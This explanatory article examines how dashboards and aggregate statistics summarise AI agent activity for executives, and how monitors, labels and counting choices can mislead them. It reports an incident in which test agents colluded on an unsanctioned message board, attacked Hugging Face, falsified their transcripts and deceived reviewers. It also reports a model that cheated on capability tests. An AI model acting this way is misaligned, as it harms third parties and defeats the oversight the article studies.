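# Showing executives what large AI systems are doing: dashboards, heat maps and the limits of aggregate monitoring

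## What executives are shown about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot replies with text, while an agent can send a payment, change a company's code, or search the web for an hour and write up what it found. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) note in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* that errors become more serious when agents transfer funds or file prescriptions, because a mistake can cost money or injure someone. Some organisations now run thousands of agents at once, and the people accountable for them rarely watch an individual agent work. They see counts, charts, colours and short reports, so their understanding of the agents is limited by what those summaries include and how accurate they are.

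A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. Cheng and colleagues divide an agent's operation into three stages: a person sets its goal and limits, the agent works, and then it either completes the task or stops short of it. They want the surrounding software to log the working stage so that people can follow and audit it. The most complete log is the transcript, which contains the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. The transcript of an agent repairing a faulty program might start with a guess at the cause, followed by the command that opened a file, the file's contents, an edit, the output of a test and another guess, and continue for hundreds of steps. Anyone who wants to know why the agent made that edit has to read the transcript.

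Executives usually see what AI agents are doing through a dashboard, a screen or page that shows several measures of a system at a glance. Most of these measures are aggregates, figures computed from many runs, such as a total, an average or a rate. Some displays add colour, as in heat maps of trust scores. Many also let users drill down from a summary figure to the individual records behind it.

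### Why nobody reads everything

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on agents in its own research work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, while *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, gives "over 30,000". Every action first passed through an automated monitor, which is software, often an AI model, that reads agent activity and labels or flags it. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000 of them, some 21,000 in total. A second monitor examined activity after the fact and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week. Other software filtered these, and about 50 a week reached a person.

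Anthropic reported these numbers about its own systems. Even if they are somewhat off, reading every transcript is hardly practical. At ten minutes per transcript, which is probably too little for a long run, reading the flagged transcripts alone would take more than 400 people working full time. Anthropic is not unusual in running thousands of agents. OpenAI announced the same month that 10,000 agents had worked together on a single famous mathematical problem, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

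An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the running example below. Early that month, the company launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, intending each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers made up no more than 3.5 per cent of them.

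The volume of records was a problem for the investigators too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's premises with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there and obtained some 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The three specialists had the full records but could not read them all, so they handed much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model use. An executive with twenty minutes before a meeting will need a summary, and it matters which summary they are given.

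### What present dashboards display

Vendors' documentation is a reasonable guide only to what their products display. Four products give a fair idea of the range of displays.

GitLab runs a platform where software teams store and change code. Its AI Governance Dashboard, still in beta, opens with three tiles that count active agents, their sessions and their tool calls over the last seven or 30 days. A session is roughly one run of an agent, and a tool call is one use of a tool, such as a single command. Each tile also shows the daily trend and the change from the previous period, so a sudden rise stands out. Cards below the tiles show which projects have the most agent activity and let the reader check whether the agents developers use match those the organisation has approved.

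All three tiles measure volume. An agent that deletes the wrong database adds one agent, one session and a few tool calls to the totals, the same as an agent that does its job. The approval card comes closer to measuring conduct, but mostly that of the developer who picked the tool. To learn what an agent did, the reader has to open a session, where GitLab keeps the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called, the model it ran on and the project it changed.

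The overview page in Sentry's *AI Agents Dashboards* is built for engineers who look after running software. It charts six things:

- agent runs over time
- calls to the underlying language model
- the same calls split by model
- duration, both as an average and as "P95", the time within which 95 per cent of runs finish
- tokens used
- tool calls

Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a token count roughly indicates the bill. Two further dashboards show estimated cost by model and errors by tool. A table below the overview charts lists individual traces, which are Sentry's step-by-step records, and clicking one opens the agent's sequence of actions. The prompts and responses appear there only if the customer has chosen to let Sentry collect personal data. An engineer can use these displays to tell whether agents have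 become slow, expensive or broken, but none of the charts measures whether the agents stayed within their task.

*Dashboard*, from SecureAuth, a company that sells software for managing access to computer systems, goes further. Beside traffic and spending, it shows how many tool calls the customer's policies blocked and which tools they blocked most often. It also counts open cases of unusual activity and how many of them are high or critical. These figures measure how agents behave, but they have two weaknesses. A call counts as blocked only if someone has written a rule against it. And the first anomalies the documentation mentions are spikes in spending and unusual tool volume, which are again measures of cost and quantity. SecureAuth describes the page as "a summary, not the record" and puts the controls for stopping an agent on other screens.

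ServiceNow's *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* (2026) has the longest inventory of the four. The產品 is for companies that route staff and customer requests through ServiceNow's software. Its performance page has 31 items, of which 23 show latency (how long something took) and eight show hourly numbers of executions or errors. Its security page has 22 items. Four concern executions that security controls blocked, and the other 18 concern configuration, such as which agents lack a list of permitted users and whose permissions an agent runs under. Configuration matters, but it describes what an agent could do, and even a perfectly configured agent can misbehave.

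ServiceNow also displays scores that an AI model generates from conversations. The model estimates the customer's satisfaction from one to five and classifies whether the agent resolved the request, whether the user showed frustration, and whether the agent was empathetic. These scores bear on conduct in the sense of how an agent treated a customer, but they would be unlikely to reveal an agent that had left its task to attack another company.

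| What the item measures | GitLab | Sentry | SecureAuth | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Agents, sessions, tool calls | Runs, model calls, tool calls | Requests, tool executions, active users | Agents, executions, tasks closed |
| Cost or consumption | None listed | Tokens, estimated model cost | Spending, tokens | "Assists" used |
| Speed | None listed | Average and P95 duration | None listed | Latency, time to close a task |
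| Technical failure | None listed | Errors, including tool errors | Timeouts and other failed calls | Errors per hour and per week |
| Conduct | Use of unapproved agents | None listed | Blocked calls, anomalies | Blocked executions, AI-generated service scores |

A low count in the row for technical failure does not show that an agent is behaving well, though a hurried reader may take it that way. SecureAuth's error figure includes events such as timeouts but excludes calls that a policy blocked, because a block is the intended outcome. This is sensible, but it means an agent could repeatedly try a forbidden action without adding to the error count. The attempts would appear only in the separate count of blocked calls, and on a page without that count, they might not appear at all.

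A jump in sessions can be the first sign of a new tool or a runaway process, and managers have good reason to watch cost. But they can seldom tell from a count alone why activity rose. OpenAI, which has published data on its own research activity, describes such figures as "relatively easy to measure" but potentially hard to interpret. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as use of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew. But the computing power available to researchers had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI's own analysts are cautious about interpreting a count of experiments, and a director should expect to learn even less from a count of tool calls.

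### Who reads the display, and what each reader has to decide

"Executive dashboard" is a loose term, and people with quite different jobs may see the same figures. Public documentation covers the products in far more detail than who at an AI company looks at them, so the division below is based on the decisions involved, not on any one company's practice.

The engineer on call responds when a system goes wrong, including at night, and has to decide within minutes whether to stop a run, restart it or leave it alone. A display like Sentry's suits this purpose because it shows errors and durations, and a click leads to the trace. GitLab's 30-day total would not help with this decision. In a case like the July incident, the engineer would have to decide whether to shut down a particular batch of test agents before anyone fully understood what they were doing.

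A safety team works more slowly and has a harder judgement to make. It must decide whether a flagged run was a harmless oddity or a real breach, whether other agents did the same, and whether to tell senior management. An aggregate can point the team towards a cluster of odd runs, but the team has to read the transcripts, and often compare them, to reach a judgement. One agent's message on a shared board might look trivial in its own transcript but matter as one of 70,000 messages and files from 1,200 agents. A team like this would work on material such as Anthropic's 50 or so weekly cases, and its picture of what the agents are doing would depend heavily on how well the software chose them.

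The chief executive decides about whole programmes, such as whether to halt a type of test, delay a model, or tell another company that agents have attacked its systems. These decisions are expensive. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after it found that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. To make such a decision, a chief executive needs to know how bad the worst confirmed case is, how many agents took part, whether the activity has stopped, and what staff have not yet been able to establish. None of the tiles and charts in the inventory above shows what staff have been unable to establish, and someone who had read the transcripts would usually have to explain how bad the worst case is.

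A board committee checks whether management's controls on AI agents work and whether management has fixed known faults. It doesn't run the agents, and it may meet only a few times a year. Its role became more formal on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. The company monitors its models and keeps them from gaining unintended access to technical systems; an internal team checks that the monitoring works; an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again; and an independent board committee oversees the controls, receives reports from both the internal team and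 the outside reviewer, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

A count of agents or tool calls is close to useless to this committee because it does not indicate whether a control works. The committee would learn more from the number of known breaches that the monitors missed, or from a list of faults that the company has left unrepaired since the last meeting. It is unclear whether directors will get such information. Business Standard notes that the accord prescribes no single testing method and that the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. For now, the companies therefore seem to have considerable influence over what their overseers read.

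## How agent activity becomes a number

Before a figure about AI agents can appear on a dashboard, software has to log what an agent did, label the action, group similar labels into categories, and count the items in each category. The figure "12 unauthorised data transfers this week", for example, depends on a log that recorded the transfers, a monitor that labelled them as unauthorised, a decision about which kinds of transfer belong in the category, and a decision to count transfers instead of the agents that made them. A mistake or an arbitrary choice at any of these steps changes the figure, and someone who reads only the dashboard is unlikely to notice.

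METR's public account of the July incident at OpenAI describes these steps in unusual detail, because the investigators wrote at length about their own errors. They worked in a hurry, so a company's routine monitoring may do better, or it may have similar faults that nobody has written down.

### What gets into the log

A count of agent activity omits any action the software failed to record. METR's copy of the message board and its roughly 1,300 transcripts both had gaps. Some messages had travelled through other channels, though the investigators believe these carried only a small minority of the traffic. The transcripts had gaps because the agents worked inside containers, isolated software environments that occasionally reset to an earlier state and erased the record of what the agent had just done. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of three to four per cent of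 what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stopped too soon. One agent's message appeared on the board two hours after its transcript ended.

To find out how much was missing from the records, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message, or the script behind it, and for one it found nothing. METR concluded that its records held a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

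That was the third attempt. On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR ran its tracing test on this set, it found the source of only three out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Even a careful count of attacking agents from the early set could not have exceeded about 285, whereas the later count was about 700.

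The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, for example from a clock on its computer, and spaced the other actions evenly in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of errors were within five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours. METR notes that the test mostly covered stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. One act of tampering appeared to predate the message board, which the investigators now attribute to a wrong timestamp, a transcript in the wrong order or a mistaken label. These times are accurate enough for a chart of messages per hour, but they may not show which of two agents acted first.

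A log can also be complete but false in places. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about seven per cent of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report on the incident acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

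These two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's monitors may have read a different record from the one the investigators received, but METR guesses that an automated grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like its own. Or the logs may have correctly stored false results that tools returned, in which case both organisations could be right. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, so it could not address the discrepancy. If the second explanation is correct, an executive who hears only that the logs were unaffected might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the transcripts are accurate throughout.

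### What the monitor flags

The automated monitor then labels some of the logged activity as suspect. It can miss a bad run, and it can flag a harmless one. The share of bad runs it catches is its true-positive rate, or TPR. The share of harmless runs it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate, or FPR. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of all runs in which the bad behaviour actually occurs, then:

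flagged share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The first term covers the bad runs that the monitor catches, and the second covers the harmless runs that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs in a month, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, involve the behaviour the company is worried about. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90 per cent catches 90 of these bad runs. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. The dashboard then shows roughly 1,090 flags, and only about one in 12 is for a bad run.

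If the number of bad runs doubles to 200, the monitor catches 180 of them and still raises about 1,000 false flags, for a total of about 1,180. The behaviour has become twice as common, but the charted total has risen by only about eight per cent. A software update that raised the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.109 per cent would produce the same rise without any change in the agents' behaviour. Chance matters more over shorter periods. With 100,000 runs a week, the doubling would raise the expected number of weekly flags from 109 to 118, while chance alone would typically move the number by about ten in either direction.

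A company that knows its monitor's error rates can work backwards from the flags to the base rate:

p = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With the figures above, this gives the correct rate of one in 10,000, but the result is very sensitive to the FPR. A count of 1,090 flags means about 44 bad runs if the monitor's true FPR is 0.105 per cent, and about 156 if it is 0.095 per cent. Few companies are likely to know their FPR that precisely.

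Reading a sample of the flagged runs shows more directly how many flags are real, and it doesn't take much work. In a random 200 of the 1,090 flags, staff should find 16 or 17 real ones. Finding out what the monitor missed is much harder. The ten missed runs are among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones, and staff who read 10,000 of these at random would probably find none. They can instead test the monitor on runs they already know to be bad, but this only gives a TPR for the kinds of bad behaviour they thought to include.

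Anthropic's figures do little to settle this sort of doubt. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor that reviews activity after the fact flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. It raises 100,000 flags a week, so it must read some 50 to 100 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless transcripts would match the lower of those rates even if every agent behaved perfectly. Anthropic's may be far more accurate, but neither Business Today nor Mint gives an error rate for it. Without one, the weekly total shows how much reviewing Anthropic has to do, but little about how its agents behave.

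### Who decides what a label means

The arithmetic requires an agreed definition of a bad run, but in practice what counts as one depends heavily on the wording of the monitor's instructions. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident, to search the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model listed the relevant entries in each stretch of transcript, explained them, and rated their importance from one to five.

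One of these sweeps produced the figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figure includes agents that attacked the company's systems and agents whose activity clearly served the attack, such as those that looked for login details online. Some may have taken part only briefly. A narrower definition of participation would have given a smaller number.

The effect was larger for another label. One sweep indicated that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks the model interpreted the instructions too narrowly, because earlier estimates were around 50 per cent. Those estimates used looser criteria and also counted some other forms of tampering. An executive would normally see only one of these figures, though both are defensible.

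A monitor can also miss behaviour it wasn't specifically set up to detect. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results, which the investigators found only in follow-up work. They then added a sweep for tampering, but it missed several cases they already knew about, so they expect the true share of altered transcripts to be somewhat higher than seven per cent.

The AI agents that interpreted the results of these sweeps wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a bland description, and the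 analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the realistic alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread. The investigators could at least go back to the transcripts when something looked odd, which a director who sees only the resulting chart cannot do.

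### How runs end up in categories

An organisation that wants to know what its agents generally do, not just whether they did one particular bad thing, needs a set of categories. Staff can write the categories themselves, but they will tend to leave out anything they did not expect. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that finds categories in the data. Its original purpose was to study how people use AI assistants such as Claude, but the approach also suits agents' transcripts.

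In *Clio*, a blog post about the paper, Willison describes the basic procedure, in which Claude summarises conversations, sorts them into clusters and then analyses the clusters. Clustering software typically converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then groups lists that are close together. A language model can read examples from each group and give it a name, such as "fixing errors in web pages". The analyst sees the names and sizes of the groups without having to read the thousands of texts inside them.

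Someone still has to decide how many clusters to use. With 20, most programming work might end up under a single heading. With 2,000, the list would again be too long for an executive to read. Neither number is more correct, but a growing problem could be visible at only one of them.

Clio is also designed to extract general patterns and trends and leave out private or sensitive details, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains. This suits research on how the public uses a chatbot, and Anthropic's introduction to Clio compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate. But the missing detail is a serious limitation for anyone supervising agents. A cluster of 4,000 runs called "software testing" could include one in which an agent tested another company's software without permission. The summary of that run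 might not mention the lack of permission, and the cluster's name almost certainly wouldn't.

Anthropic continues to use privacy-preserving analysis of this kind, including in the January edition of the Economic Index, its recurring study of how people and businesses use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The report also estimates how often Claude succeeds at different tasks, and then what share of each occupation Claude can perform, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does well and that matter more to the job. The result is a single percentage for an occupation such as data entry clerk. Calculating it requires judgments, by people or software, about what task each conversation involved, whether Claude succeeded, and how important the task is.

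METR sorted the messages on the board differently. Its investigators gave an AI agent rough notes on the projects they had already noticed and asked for a more detailed list. The agent produced 56 subcategories, which the investigators call flawed but detailed. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to a subcategory based on what the agents were doing when they wrote or read it. The investigators did this at the last minute and did not have time to check exactly what information the model received.

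They then combined the 56 subcategories into a few broad groups. They had wanted to separate messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the automated scorer directly, but merged the two because the model was very unreliable at telling them apart. The decision was sensible and they explained it, but their chart therefore cannot show how much effort went into falsifying records, which a safety team might particularly want to know. Broad categories can also hide a change in seriousness. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during a training run while the more significant kind rose sharply.

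### What counts as one

Even with good labels and sensible categories, the total depends on what counts as a single item. The storage area that agents used as a message board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments, because the agents had split roughly 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of pieces each. After reassembling the pieces, METR reported about 70,000 messages and files. It also built a second dataset of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, but it thinks this number is too high because it includes duplicates and messages that agents tried but failed to post.

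The choice of unit changes the proportions as well as the total. Fragments of files made up 87 per cent of the 1.2 million entries, so in a chart of entries the board would look like a place where agents mainly exchanged files. If the chart counted whole files instead of fragments, files would be only about eight per cent of the messages and files, and agents would seem to have used the board mainly to talk.

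Anthropic's figure for blocked actions, one decision in 47,000, has a similar problem. A single run can involve a great many decisions, so the share of runs with a blocked action can be much higher than the share of decisions blocked. If a typical run had 1,000 decisions, a number assumed here for illustration, and the blocks were spread evenly, about one run in 47 would include a blocked action. If the blocks came in bursts, fewer runs would be affected.

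METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a counting rule can change a headline figure. METR measures AI models by their "50% time horizon". It gives a model software tasks of varying difficulty and uses the time people need for the same tasks to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this does not mean that the model can run for eight hours without stopping.

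GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It had to decide what to do with those attempts, and calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
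|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard rule counts cheating as a failure, which seems fair because the model hasn't done the task it was set. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, in which case the rule understates its ability. Counting these attempts as successes can overstate ability, since a model may find a loophole in a task that it could never have solved.

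Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more. This scarcity helps explain why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of rule also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

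METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. An executive would be better off with that judgement and the reasons for it than with any of the three numbers, though a number is much easier to put on a dashboard.

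### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than one per cent in February. The figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

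The index may have weaknesses at each step. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint. An agent leaves a written record of almost everything it does, while a researcher may spend an afternoon thinking and write down two sentences. The index will overstate Claude's share of the work if these records leave out too much of what people do.

The company then used its own models to rate the work. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method for such measurements. The July investigation gives some reason to take the risk seriously, because METR worried that its AI analysts had exaggerated how impressive the agents' activities were. A similar tendency at Anthropic would push ratings up from "collaborates" to "leads". But METR's concern was about a different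 company's model doing a different job, so it is only suggestive.

The formula for flagged runs gives a rough check if we treat "leads" as the flag and assume that the models wrongly give this label to a fixed share of lower-level work. In February they gave it to less than one per cent of all the work. If the same models rated both months in the same way, their false-positive rate can't have been much above one per cent, even if Claude led none of the work in February. That is far too low to explain the 26 per cent in August.

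But the error rate may have changed. By August more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and much of it may have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are more likely. For example, an engineer who gives an agent a one-line instruction and then corrects it four times could be directing it closely or only supervising it. So there is good reason to believe that Claude's share rose a lot, but less reason to believe that it reached 26 per cent rather than, say, 18 or 35.

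It is also unclear what the 26 per cent is a percentage of. The press accounts do not explain whether longer and more important tasks count for more. If a one-line bug fix counts as much as a month-long experiment, Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still lead most of the important work.

Retelling can make the figures even less clear. Ghaffary writes that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work and "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work", which a reader could take as separate shares adding up to more than 100 per cent. Mint and Raj report that Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, so collaboration alone would account for about two-thirds.

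People outside Anthropic could check at least the ratings. Raj reports that the company plans to bring in third-party evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics. If these evaluators rated a random sample of 400 tasks by hand, they could estimate Claude's share to within about four percentage points and see how often the models' ratings differed from their own.

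## What totals, averages and rates leave out

Many different situations can produce the same total, average or rate, so a dashboard's figures leave out a great deal even when the logs are complete, the monitor makes no mistakes, and everyone agrees on what each label means. Ten violations in a week could mean that ten agents each made one trivial slip, or that one agent tried ten times to break into the payroll system.

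### Different data, same summary

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four invented data sets to persuade his colleagues to draw more graphs. He thought too many of them had learned that calculations are exact, that graphs are rough, and that looking at the data is a form of cheating. Each set has 11 pairs of values, x and y. In all four, x averages 9, y averages 7.5, the correlation between them is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x.

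Imagine that each point is a team, that x is the number of agents it runs, and that y is its average number of violations a week. Each data set is then a different company. A written summary would give all four companies the same finding, which is that every extra agent goes with another half a violation a week. The graphs look nothing alike:

- In the first company the teams scatter loosely around the line, and the summary is fair.
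- In the second they follow a smooth curve. Violations rise until a team has 11 agents and then fall.
- In the third, ten teams lie almost exactly on a shallower line. The remaining team, with 13 agents, has 12.7 violations, where the pattern of the others would suggest about 8.5.
- In the fourth, ten teams run eight agents each, and the only evidence that size matters is a single team with 19.

Cherry, in *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets*, recalculates the line for the third set without its outlier. The slope drops from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for rises from 67 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. The head of the company in the third set should talk to the team behind that outlier. The head of the company in the fourth should first check whether the figures for the team of 19 are correct.

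Anscombe never explained how he made his data sets, and for decades people had no good way to make more. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) found a simple one in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*. Their program repeatedly moves a point or two in an existing data set by a tiny random amount. It keeps the change only if the averages, standard deviations (which measure spread) and correlation stay the same to two decimal places. It also favours moves that bring the points closer to a target shape, but accepts some others early on to avoid getting stuck. After 200,000 rounds, or about ten minutes on a laptop, the points form a star or a set of parallel lines.

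"Same Stats, Different Graphs" describes a program that turned the Datasaurus, a scatter plot by Alberto Cairo that looks like a dinosaur, into a dozen other pictures with the same five statistics. This works because a dataset has far more coordinates than there are statistics to hold steady. In an earlier example in the paper, each dataset has 182 points and so 364 coordinates, which leaves the points almost entirely free to move.

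More robust statistics don't solve the problem. Matejka and Fitzmaurice repeated the exercise while holding constant the medians and the spread of the middle half of the data, and again got very different pictures. Some charts also hide these differences. Matejka and Fitzmaurice produced six differently shaped datasets with identical box plots, a common type of chart that shows the median, the middle half of the data and roughly how far the rest extends.

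These artificial data sets show how much a summary can hide, but not how often that happens. With AI agents, summaries are likely to hide four differences in practice that matter a good deal for oversight: how serious the violations are, where they are concentrated, whether the mix of work has changed, and whether the agents fail together.

### Severity

A count of violations gives a minor one the same weight as a serious one. That is why the overall rate of unauthorised communication at OpenAI could stay level while the more significant cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI measured both rates after one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the hacking in July, by reviewing the model's recorded reasoning. A training run is the long process in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the results.

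OpenAI published the overall rate and the rate of significant cases as separate charts and did not give the values in its text. The chart of significant cases has an enlarged vertical scale, so these cases probably remained a small share of the total. Readers who missed the difference in scale could overestimate how common they were. But readers would have concluded that nothing was changing if they had seen only the overall rate.

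A weekly total can hide a rise in serious cases. Suppose 1,000 of a company's runs in one week involve unauthorised communication, and ten of these are serious. Some months later the weekly total is still 1,000, but 60 are serious. Serious cases have increased sixfold, but a chart of the total shows no change. Even if the minor cases had stayed at 990 instead of falling to 940, the total would have risen by only five per cent. Chance alone would typically move it by about three per cent in either direction, so few executives would think the rise important.

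An average severity score can also hide a rare disaster. If a monitor rates 10,000 runs on a scale from zero to ten, and one run's score rises from two to ten, the average rises by only 0.0008.

A company could instead weight each violation by its seriousness, but then the weights largely determine the result. In the example above, if a serious case counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total rises by 41 per cent. If it counts as much as 100, the total more than triples. Both weights are defensible, and a reader who sees only the weighted total cannot tell which one the company chose.

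Showing serious cases on their own line, as OpenAI did, is simpler. But the counts are small, so a rise from 10 cases to 14 could easily be chance, and a company that reacts to every such rise will waste a lot of time. The separate line still seems worthwhile, because staff can read all 14 transcripts but could never read 1,000.

### Concentration

An average also makes a problem look evenly spread across everything it covers. At most six per cent of the agents in the July tests used the message board, which might suggest that any agent on any task had a small chance of going astray.

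OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set, or 22 per cent, had never been answered correctly by any model. Yet these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

If 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed were unsolved, and there were only 198 unsolved tasks, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks in all. At most about 15 of those were among the 700 tasks that some model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

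An executive who sees only the six per cent might order new restrictions on every agent, while one who sees the breakdown would probably first ask why the company was giving agents tasks that nobody could show to be possible. Removing the 198 tasks would have taken away the usual trigger, but the agents would still have been inclined to look for a way round the next hard task. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, so the problem was concentrated in long efforts as well as hopeless tasks.

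The 93 per cent figure counts tasks, so it does not show how many messages each task prompted. One unsolved task may have prompted thousands and another only two. The messages were also spread unevenly among the agents, which the average of about 58 messages and files each does not show. METR estimates that a single agent, which had taken on the role of coordinator, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active.

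### A changing mix of work

A rate can fall while every part of the business gets worse. Suppose a company divides its runs into low-risk work, such as summarising documents, and high-risk work, such as changing live systems:

| | Month one: runs | Violations | Rate | Month two: runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 19,000 | 228 | 1.2% |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
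| All runs | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% | 20,000 | 348 | 1.74% |

Both kinds of work became a fifth more likely to produce a violation, but the overall rate fell from 1.9 to 1.74 per cent. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the overall rate depends on the size of each group as well as its rate:

overall rate = (share of low-risk runs × their rate) + (share of high-risk runs × their rate)

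Easy work made up 90 per cent of the total in month one and 95 per cent in month two. If the mix had stayed the same, the overall rate in month two would have been 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.28 per cent. So worse behaviour pushed the rate up by 0.38 percentage points, and the larger share of easy work pulled it down by 0.54.

An overall median can rise while the median of every group within it falls. *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) gives an example from American wages between 2000 and 2013. After inflation, the median weekly wage rose by 0.9 per cent, but it fell by 7.9 per cent among workers who had not finished school, by 1.2 per cent among those with at least a bachelor's degree, and by amounts in between for the other education groups. The overall median rose because the number of employed graduates, who earn more, grew by a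 third. When the New York Times published these figures, some readers thought the discrepancy proved that the journalist had made a mistake, and the newspaper ran a second article to explain it.

Armstrong and Wattenberg argue that cases milder than a reversal are in some ways more dangerous. If the overall rate and the group rates all move in the same direction but by different amounts, nothing looks wrong, and an analyst may credit a new safeguard with an improvement that came mostly from a change in the mix of work.

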